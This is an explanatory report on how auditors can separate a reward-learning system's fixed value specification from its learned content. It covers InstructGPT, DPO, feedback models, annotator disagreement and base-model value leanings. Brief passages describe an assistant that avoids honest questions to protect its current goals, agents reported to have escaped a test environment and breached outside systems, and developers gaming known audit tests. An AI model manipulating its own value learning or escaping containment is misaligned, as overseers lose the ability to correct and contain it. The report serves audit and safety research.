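# Verifying the separation of fixed value specifications from learned content in reward-learning systems

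## What is fixed and what is learned when a system learns its reward

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what to pursue from human feedback, such as choices between answers, ratings, and sometimes plain behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal down. The usual reason, given in the essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, is that even small errors in a hand-written specification can lead to bad results, while machine learning is good at using data to narrow down a vast space of hypotheses.

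Before any feedback arrives, a developer must write instructions for the people who will give it, assume a rule that connects their choices with their values, pick an update procedure, and choose the weights (the network's numerical parameters) from which training starts. Together these make up the fixed value specification. Whatever training then adds to the system is its learned content. A developer may tell an outside auditor that its system's values come only from the documented specification and the feedback. Following one training run from start to finish helps show what the auditor would have to check.

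### One training run

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model that continues text, into an assistant named InstructGPT. Developers have since changed much of the method, but the paper describes its parts in unusual detail. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, gave them written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These labellers first wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers.

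Labellers then ranked four to nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. They started with the fine-tuned model, removed its last layer, and trained the rest to give the higher score to the answer the labeller preferred in each pair.

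Going from choices to scores takes a rule, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(a person prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If answer 1 scores 2 and answer 2 scores 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so it predicts that people will pick answer 1 in roughly 73 of 100 such comparisons. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because only the difference counts. The InstructGPT researchers fixed the zero point themselves by adding a constant so that the labellers' own example answers scored 0 on average. During training, the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the labeller's choice, so less probable choices produce a larger loss and change the parameters more. With scores of 2 and 1, the loss is about 0.31 if the labeller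 chose answer 1 and about 1.31 if the labeller chose answer 2.

This formula serves as the feedback model, an assumption about how a person's values produce the choices from which the system learns. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) explains, the choices are assumed to come from a reward that nobody has access to. The formula also has only one reward for everybody, so a single labeller who wavers and two labellers who firmly disagree can leave the same trace in the data. Disagreement was common in the InstructGPT run, where labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time (the match with the 0.73 above is a coincidence).

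Last, the researchers trained the policy, the model that actually answers users. It started as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It wrote answers to prompts from a set of about 31,000 that carried no human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the weights so that high-scoring answers became more likely. A penalty limited how far the policy could move. In effect PPO maximised

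r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to that answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a frozen reference model, which is the fine-tuned model before PPO. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, so without the penalty the policy can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates.

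| Component | Who sets it | Does training change it? | How it bears on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling instructions | The developer's researchers | No, though people can revise them between rounds | They tell labellers what counts as better; in this run helpfulness to the user took priority during training |
| Choice of labellers | The developer, through a screening test | No | The labellers' judgements are the direct evidence of preference |
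| Prompts | Customers and labellers, after the developer's filtering | No | They determine the questions on which anyone states a preference |
| Feedback model (Bradley–Terry) | The developer | No | It converts choices into scores, and any mistake about people passes into the scores |
| Loss, update rule and β | The developer | No | They determine how strongly choices move scores, and scores move behaviour |
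| Base model (GPT-3) | The developer, through pretraining on internet text | Training alters copies; the original stays as it was | It supplies the starting weights of both the reward model and the policy |
| Reference model | Training on the labellers' example answers | Not after the developer freezes it | It anchors the policy to one earlier way of answering |
| Comparisons | Labellers, ranking answers that models wrote | New rounds can add more | They are the data to which the reward model fits its scores |
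| Reward model's parameters | Training | Yes, until policy training starts | Their scores stand in for human judgement |
| Policy's weights | Training | Yes | They produce what users see |

The reference model is hard to classify as fixed or learned because it is learned in one stage of training and held fixed in the next. The same is true of the reward model, which is learned first and then held fixed once PPO begins. "Fixed" always means fixed during a particular stage, so developers who use the word should tell the auditor which stage they mean.

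A fixed part can also visibly affect behaviour. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had instructed labellers to reward epistemic humility, but they did not test this. An auditor with only the finished model would have seen the hedging but could not have traced it to the labelling instructions.

### How the boundary moves with the design

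In InstructGPT, the learned reward is a separate model from the policy, so an auditor can use it to score answers without involving the policy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, does not use a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the same penalised objective and the known result that, for any reward r, the best policy is a reweighting of the reference model's probabilities.

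π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would take a huge amount of computation, since it sums over every possible answer. But Bradley–Terry depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. The resulting formula for human choices uses the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward. Training can then fit the policy to the comparisons directly, as a classification problem. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty remains implicitly through the reference model.

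Suppose β is 0.1, and the policy gives the preferred answer twice the probability that the reference model gave it, and the rejected answer half. The implied scores are then about 0.07 and −0.07, and the formula gives the preferred answer a probability of about 0.53. To reach the 0.73 of the earlier example, the two log-ratios would have to differ by 10, so the policy would have to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 22,000. A factor this large can build up from small changes in the probability of each word, since an answer may run to hundreds of words.

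Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every class of rewards consistent with Bradley–Terry, where two rewards belong to the same class if their difference depends only on the prompt. But an auditor now finds the reward and policy in the same weights, and the reward is undefined until someone specifies the reference model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) noted that, under mild conditions, one can treat any model as the reward-tuned version of any other and compute the reward that would have produced it. They did this with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, which are separate model families. So an auditor who recovers an implicit reward from a pair of models has learned how they differ, but doesn't yet have evidence that anyone trained one from the other on preferences.

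A third arrangement comes from theory. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent with a pool of possible utility functions (rules that assign a value to each complete history of the agent's actions and observations) and a probability for each, which changes with experience. In simplified notation the agent picks the action a with the highest

Σₕ P(h | a) · Σᵤ P(U | h) · U(h)

where h ranges over the histories that might follow and U over the pool. The agent weighs each future by the utility functions that it would find credible in that future. A delivery drone, the example in *Value learners & wireheading*, shows how this runs. Say its pool holds two functions, one that values leaving a sandwich at the front door and one that values bringing it to the customer's desk, with a probability of one half each. The customer sends a message that is four times as likely if the desk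 is what matters. Bayes' rule moves the probability of the desk function to 0.8, and the drone's plans shift accordingly.

In this design, the pool, the prior probabilities and the rule P(U | h) for reading evidence are fixed. The drone learns the current probabilities and its beliefs about the world. If the customer wants the sandwich left with a neighbour and the pool has no function for that, no message can add one. The rule for reading evidence also needs an account of human error. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) points out that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, assumes that people act effectively to get what they want, and proposes also inferring some values from other values. In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, one suggestion is to trust people only when they describe how they want their lives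 to go. The reply is that this also hard-codes an assumption about people, which may be wrong.

Later work has continued to use Dewey's setting. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, had the agent use its reward signal to learn a utility function, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still work with agents of this family. The setting is attractive for verification because the specification is explicit. One could in principle read the prior, which nobody can do with the starting weights of a language model.

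Commercial developers have meanwhile moved some of the reward back into the fixed part. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a checking function, such as a unit test that runs the program the policy has written. An auditor can read such a test line by line. Developers also use language models as graders, which read a transcript and return a score. A grader may stay frozen throughout the run, but it is still learned content, shaped by whatever training it received earlier.

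### Three claims that need separate checks

The literature has no settled vocabulary for a developer's claim that a system's values come from where the documents say they do. This report introduces both the division into containment, origin and independence and these names.

The containment claim is that everything affecting the system's values lies in the parts the developer has declared to hold it. This claim can fail because of the starting weights. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit value leanings from their base models even when the preference data and fine-tuning procedure are identical. A developer could make the claim true by adding the base model to the declared parts, but the claim would then be nearly empty, because the declaration would cover billions of parameters that no one can read as a statement of values. Checking containment is therefore useful only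 when someone can inspect the declared parts.

The origin claim is that the learned content came from the declared data by the declared procedure. A developer can make this claim in good faith and still be wrong because of an ordinary engineering mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders in some of OpenAI's training runs accidentally had access to the policy's chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI discovered this only after building an automatic detector and scanning stored records of previous runs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic, which exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and went unnoticed across several models.

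The independence claim is that what the system learns does not alter the fixed parts or the feedback they receive. InstructGPT did not fully fit a literal reading of this claim, because some of the answers its labellers ranked came from policies already trained with PPO, so what the policy had learned influenced which answers they compared. The InstructGPT paper notes that the cycle of collecting comparisons and retraining can be repeated indefinitely. This may well be harmless, and it keeps the reward model accurate on the policy's current answers. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) raises the more serious possibility that an agent that already has values, and expects to acquire new ones, can have a motive to manipulate the process that teaches them. For example, an assistant that does well under its current goals has a reason not to ask its user an honest question if it predicts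 that the answer would replace those goals. A learning process is called "riggable" if the learner's conduct can shift the reward it expects to learn. The overview of value learning on the forum LessWrong notes that human values are also somewhat mutable and that an advanced system could affect them.

### What an auditor can get hold of

An auditor's access determines which of these claims they can test. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions that are easiest to apply to reward learning. With black-box access, the auditor designs inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of the words in an answer or a selection of activations (the values that pass through the network as it runs). White-box access covers the whole system, including weights, activations and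 gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. With "de facto" white-box access, the auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. Outside-the-box access covers source code, documentation, training data, hyperparameters and the developer's internal test results, and an auditor may have plenty of it without ever querying the model.

Other papers define the access levels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and the training pipeline as part of white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes some fine-tuning in grey-box access, which Casper and colleagues do not. The narrower definition of white-box access suits the present problem better because it separates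 the weights, which are evidence of what the system has become, from the data and logs, which are evidence of how it got there. An auditor who has only the weights has little basis for judging an origin claim.

A description of access also needs to name the model. If an audit report mentions only "grey-box access", readers can't tell which model it means. A customer of an assistant has black-box access to the policy and no access to the reward model behind it. Reading the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy takes answer probabilities from two models, the policy and its reference.

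How much access an audit needs is disputed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it considers query results guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee is weaker when the developer knows the tests, because, as Casper and colleagues observe, the developer can adjust the outputs on those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors verify that the system under evaluation matches the one in use. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a cheating developer with 1,500 small classifiers. Access to internals was decisive when the auditor had to tell whether a reported response belonged to the query or to some other input, but more queries and more computing power helped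 more than deeper access when the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. The exact trade-offs may not carry over from these toy classifiers to reward models, but what an auditor should bargain for clearly depends on the question being audited.

Actual access can fall below all of these levels. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it.

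## How values enter through the parts treated as fixed

An auditor can test the containment claim by changing each part separately, holding the data and instructions constant, and checking whether the learned reward changes. Researchers have run similar tests on the feedback model and the starting weights. Written rules are harder to test because different models may interpret the same text differently.

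### What people are assumed to be choosing

A developer who adopts the Bradley–Terry formula still has to decide what the scores measure. That matters most when people compare stretches of behaviour, such as two short clips of a robot at work. Most researchers assume that people add up the reward in each clip and tend to prefer the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people look instead at how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

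regret = V*(start) − ( total reward in the clip + V*(end) )

V* is the most reward anyone could still collect from a given situation. The same formula for choices can use either a clip's total reward or its regret, and a larger total or a smaller regret makes the clip more likely to be chosen.

Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows it moving two steps towards the goal, and another shows it moving two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that about 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

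To compare the regret and summed-reward models on real choices, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which every reward was an amount of money, then asked them to choose between pairs of clips. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for a coin toss. This means the regret model typically gave the choices people made a probability of about 0.57, compared with 0.54 for summed reward, so regret describes people's choices better, but neither model describes them well.

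The assumption mattered most when data were scarce. With about 180 choices or more, both models led to near-optimal driving, but with 90 or fewer, the regret model did so more often. The summed-reward model's performance also depended on a second batch of comparisons, which Knox and colleagues had collected solely to improve it. Without that batch, the model produced driving worse than random.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up paper by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, analyses what happens when people choose by regret but the developer assumes they choose by summed reward. The learned numbers still explain the choices, but they estimate the "optimal advantage", which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. In the vehicle example, the true reward is −1 for every step, but the learned numbers are 0 for a step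 towards the goal and −2 for a step away.

If the estimate is exact, this mistake doesn't change the best behaviour. The best action in each situation scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an agent gets the highest total only by taking a best action every time. But real estimates contain errors. If the scores around a loop add up to slightly more than 0, an agent that maximises the total can circle forever and never finish. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent has a reason to end the task even when it should continue.

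Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks. They compared an agent that maximised the total with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding clips that continued after the end of the task, with a reward of 0, partly corrected the scores.

This mistake also matters to an auditor because the component the developer labelled "reward" mixes values with facts about the training environment. An advantage depends on what else the agent could have done. If a road closes, the step that scored −2 for leading away from the goal may become the best step available. The learned numbers would then be wrong, while a true reward of −1 per step would still give the right answer.

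Knox and colleagues point out that developers of assistants such as InstructGPT train on comparisons of single replies and then optimise each reply separately. Under those conditions, the same program can be understood as learning either a reward or an advantage, and reading the code would not show which interpretation is correct. The difference starts to matter if someone reuses the scores to plan across a whole conversation.

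### How much a wrong assumption can distort the reward

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so the practical issue is whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one encouraging result for systems that infer rewards from demonstrations, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

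The discouraging result applies to any task with continuous actions. However small the error allowed in the model of human behaviour, there is a possible person who stays within that error in every situation but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two rewards is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by changing their behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data set, and real people are unlikely to deviate from the model in that pattern.

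The encouraging result needs an assumption about how people respond to reward. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead them to switch to vanilla. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

Here θ̃ stands for the inferred reward parameters and θ* for the true ones. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between how the person acts and how the model expects them to act. The constant c reflects how strongly behaviour responds to changes in the reward. If D is 0.05 and c is 1, the bound is 0.1. If c is 0.01 instead, the bound is 10, which may allow almost any value of θ̃.

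Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases and real human demonstrations, in grid tasks and a spacecraft-landing game, and found that small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward. This is fairly reassuring, but a developer can't satisfy an auditor by citing the theorem alone, because both c and D depend on how people really behave, which the developer doesn't know. The proof also assumes that perfect knowledge of human behaviour would single out one reward, which is often untrue.

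The errors in current systems may not be small either. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct type of human bias with inference that always assumed a noisily rational person. The harm from using the wrong type was far larger than the differences between biases. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further off. A system that assumes foresight infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

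Optimisation can then make the error worse, since the policy shifts towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* lists objectives that are robust to misspecification among the most important open problems in the area. Averaging several reward models is a partial remedy, because it reduces errors specific to any one of them, but it won't remove an error that they all share. Reward models fitted with the same wrong feedback model may well share one.

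Developers can also try to change how people choose so that their choices fit the formula. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this without changing the underlying reward. They showed people the calculated totals or regrets, trained people to judge by one of these quantities, or changed only the wording of the question. Showing the numbers and training people both brought choices close to the intended model. But showing the numbers requires already knowing the reward, so it is only a proof of concept. And in a follow-up, people who had to apply their training to a new task did not conform to one of the models at all, possibly because they were tired. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some models in some settings.

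These experiments matter for containment because people working from the same reward produced different data when the interface changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also describe earlier findings that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will shape a learning system. They suggest treating human judgements as survey measurements. On that view, a declaration is incomplete if it lists the labelling instructions but omits the on-screen question, the annotators' training and what they were told about the purpose of their work.

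### What happens when people disagree

Developers usually merge comparisons from many people and train one reward model on them, without including in its input who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator had in mind.

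Standard training provably handles hidden context according to a known voting rule, the Borda count. Given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank the options by how often each wins on average against the others.

Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers are in this group, and that mentioning the grant reduces the benefit to each of them by 1 unit but increases the benefit to each low-income student by 20 units. The average benefit of mentioning it is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so a chatbot meant to maximise average benefit should mention the grant. But customers prefer the answer without the grant in 80% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model scores that answer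 log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher.

If the grant were worth 200 units to a low-income student, the comparisons would be the same, because they record which answer a person prefers, not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are.

The Borda count isn't always the worse choice. If hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, it ranks the options as the average does. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Still, how much a strong minority preference should count is a moral choice. Here a loss function and a decision to pool the data determine the answer, so an auditor who reads only the labelling guide would not find that choice.

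The Borda count also depends on which options people get to compare. Suppose 60 of 100 people rank A above B above C, and the other 40 rank B above C above A. If they compare only A and B, A wins 60 to 40. If C is included, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 100% with C, an average of 70%, so the learned scores put B above A even though nobody has changed their mind. The 60 people who prefer A could restore its lead by falsely ranking C above B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive to misreport. To check containment, an auditor therefore needs to know how the developer picked the options for comparison as well as how people labelled them.

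### What the starting weights bring

The clearest evidence that a base model passes values on to the reward model built from it comes from Christian and colleagues.

Their method builds on exhaustive token search, which members of the same team had introduced in 2025. A token is a word or piece of a word from the fixed list a model can read and write. The researchers ask a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", submit each token on the list as an answer, and rank the scores. This is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. In the 2025 study, the same developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

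To see whether this was a general pattern, the 2026 study tested ten leading reward models from a public ranking, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. It used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring every token 54 times in ten models would have taken too much computation, so for this comparison the researchers scored nouns from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists. One dictionary covers "agency", meaning individual goals and achievement (*success*, *skills*), and "communion", meaning relationships with others (*love*, *friends*).

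When the question was about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized (a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the group averages differed by a little under half a standard deviation).

The difference also appeared at the top of the rankings, where it is most likely to influence a policy trained on the scores. In a search of all the tokens that both families share, the Gemma models' top ten answers included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama models' top ten included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

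The second dictionary, which covers moral concerns, gave less consistent results. Gemma models ranked words about care higher than the other family did when asked for the best thing and lower when asked for the worst, as expected if they valued care more. But for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference between the families went in the same direction for both questions. That is hard to call a preference, and may mean only that one family gives such words higher scores in general. Asking both questions is therefore a useful safeguard for anyone who repeats the test.

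The ten models also differed in other ways. Three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models had more than 8 billion. To address this, Christian and colleagues also looked at how likely the underlying language models were to write each word. They found the same split between agency and communion in both the instruction-tuned versions and the earlier versions that had only been pretrained, so the leaning was there before anyone trained a reward model.

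They also computed the implicit reward between pairs of language models. The plain difference in log-probabilities gives huge values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it:

score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to a token. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.3, the score is about 0.22. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a billion, the unweighted difference in log probabilities is much larger, about 6.9, but the weighted score is almost zero. As a check, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure recovered all ten. They then compared Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

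In the most direct test of containment, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama with 3 billion parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, using the same preference data, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. If the data and procedure had determined the values, the two models should have ranked the words alike. On a data set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed for roughly the first third of training, but then stopped narrowing before it closed.

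With samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second data set, the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the sample grew, and the researchers concluded that about 100,000 or more comparisons seemed necessary to mitigate it. Which data set they used made little difference. But each run went through its data twice, so larger samples also meant more training steps, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The researchers also used low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by leaving the original weights in place and training a small set of added ones. Training all the weights might or might not remove more of the leaning.

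An auditor shouldn't treat 100,000 comparisons as a safe threshold, because the gap persisted in two other cases. In the first, reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, leaned towards communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma. Their lean did not fade during training on the 77,000 comparisons and, if anything, seemed to grow. Their gap with the other two families remained even after training on more than 100,000 comparisons. In the second case, an outside team had trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on more than 630,000 comparisons, and the two still differed strikingly. That team had added a term to the training objective that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings. Christian and colleagues did not run the experiment that would show whether it did.

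Single words are also limited evidence of a reward model's values. An auditor can't tell from a preference for the word "freedom" how the model will score two long answers about a family dispute. The 2025 study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but there were too many possible answers to try them all, so it searched for near-best ones. The controlled runs used only small models, although the split also appears in the larger reward models on the public ranking. Christian and colleagues mostly tracked agency and communion, so a reward model in which that gap has closed may still differ on values that nobody has measured.

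### Written rules and the judges who apply them

The written part of a fixed value specification seems the easiest to audit, because anyone can read the texts and confirm that they haven't changed during training. These texts include the labelling instructions and often a longer document about how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. They can also include rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer.

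But a text doesn't produce a score until a person or a model applies it. In one common arrangement, a language model receives a written principle and two answers, picks the answer that fits the principle better, and thereby supplies a comparison for training. With a rubric, the reward may take the form

r(x, y) = w₁ · g(c₁, x, y) + w₂ · g(c₂, x, y) + …

The criteria c and their weights w are fixed, and an auditor can read them. The function g, which scores how well answer y to prompt x meets each criterion, is usually a language model and therefore learned content.

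Suppose a user asks whether to turn down a promotion to live near an ageing parent. The rubric has two criteria of equal weight, "respects the user's right to decide" and "shows concern for the people affected". One answer sets out the options and leaves the choice open, and another encourages the user to talk to the family first. A grader might give the first answer 0.9 and 0.5 on the two criteria and the second 0.6 and 0.7, so the first wins by 1.4 to 1.3. Another grader might give the first 0.7 and 0.4 and the second 0.6 and 0.8, so the second wins by 1.4 to 1.1. Both graders have read the rubric correctly, but they differ over how much concern counts as enough, which the rubric doesn't specify.

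Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that human annotators also have substantial discretion when they interpret principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and that their judgements often vary. The evidence for language models is less direct. Christian and colleagues found leanings towards agency or communion in instruction-tuned models, the kind of model that developers use as graders. Those leanings could plausibly affect how a grader applies a vague criterion, but the experiments measured preferences between words and did not test the use of rubrics.

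The judge has even more discretion when two instructions in the text conflict. An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how training can settle such a conflict without a written rule. They used a public data set from Anthropic in which annotators chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless answer in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on the whole set, without indicating in the third model's training data which instruction applied to which comparison. They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. One answer in each pair was safe, and the other gave the harmful help.

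| Comparisons used for training | How often the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Merging two sets of judgements, each made under a clear instruction, made the harmful answer win a quarter of the time, a rate nobody had chosen. An auditor could have seen from the instructions that they might conflict, but not how often each would prevail.

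The last two columns come from a method that can reveal such conflicts. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that return a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version uses a bell curve with a mean and a variance, and the other assigns probabilities to fixed score levels. In both, r² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from hidden context, so a low r² suggests that annotators were applying different standards. When the researchers merged the two halves of the data, r² fell in both versions.

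An auditor could compute r² without knowing what the hidden context was, which helps when nobody recorded it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who interpret the same instructions differently may in effect be labelling for different objectives. But r² has no natural threshold for passing. One version gave 0.53 for the merged data and the other gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone, so a value can be interpreted only by comparing it with those of other data sets scored in the same way. r² also doesn't show what the disagreement is about, so someone has to read the answers with the widest ranges to find out.

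A developer can also use the ranges to be cautious, by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. In the categorical version, this reduced how often the harmful answer won from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of agreement on helpfulness. The degree of caution is then another fixed part that affects values, and the developer should declare it along with the rest.

For a written specification, the declared parts have to include the judge. If the judge is a language model, the developer should name the exact version and the prompt that presents the text to it. An auditor with access to both can keep the text fixed, substitute another judge, and count how many verdicts change. If many do, the text leaves much of the decision to the judge. A low count is weaker evidence that the text is clear, because two judges built on the same base model may agree due to a shared bias.

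## What feedback can and cannot reveal about a learned reward

Even when a developer has described the labellers correctly and collected unlimited comparisons, several reward functions may fit the data equally well. The reward is then only "partially identifiable". Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity each common kind of feedback leaves.

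In assistants such as InstructGPT, the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer about tax and subtracting 3 from the score of every answer about gardening would therefore leave its predictions unchanged. This is harmless for the policy, which never has to choose between a tax answer and a gardening answer. But an auditor who averages the scores by topic could wrongly conclude that the system places less value on gardening, because the feedback does not determine how scores compare across topics.

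### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues treat a source of feedback as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can separate R₁ from R₂, so f sorts all possible rewards into groups. They treat the intended use of the reward as a second function g, which might, for example, turn a reward into the best policy for it. The ambiguity does no harm if

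f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can determine how those answers rank, but not the average score for each topic. An auditor therefore can't judge whether a learned reward is good enough without first specifying its use. Further analysis can't recover what the feedback left out, because if two rewards produce identical feedback, any analysis of that feedback gives the same result for both.

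### Potential shaping

The best-known harmless change to a reward is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It starts from a potential Φ, a number attached to each state of the environment, with 0 at states where the task ends. The shaped reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

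In one example, an agent moves from state A to B to C, where the task ends. The discount is 0.9, and the first step earns a reward of 0 and the second earns 1. State B then gets a potential of 10, while A and C get 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| B to C | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |
| Discounted total from A | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 |

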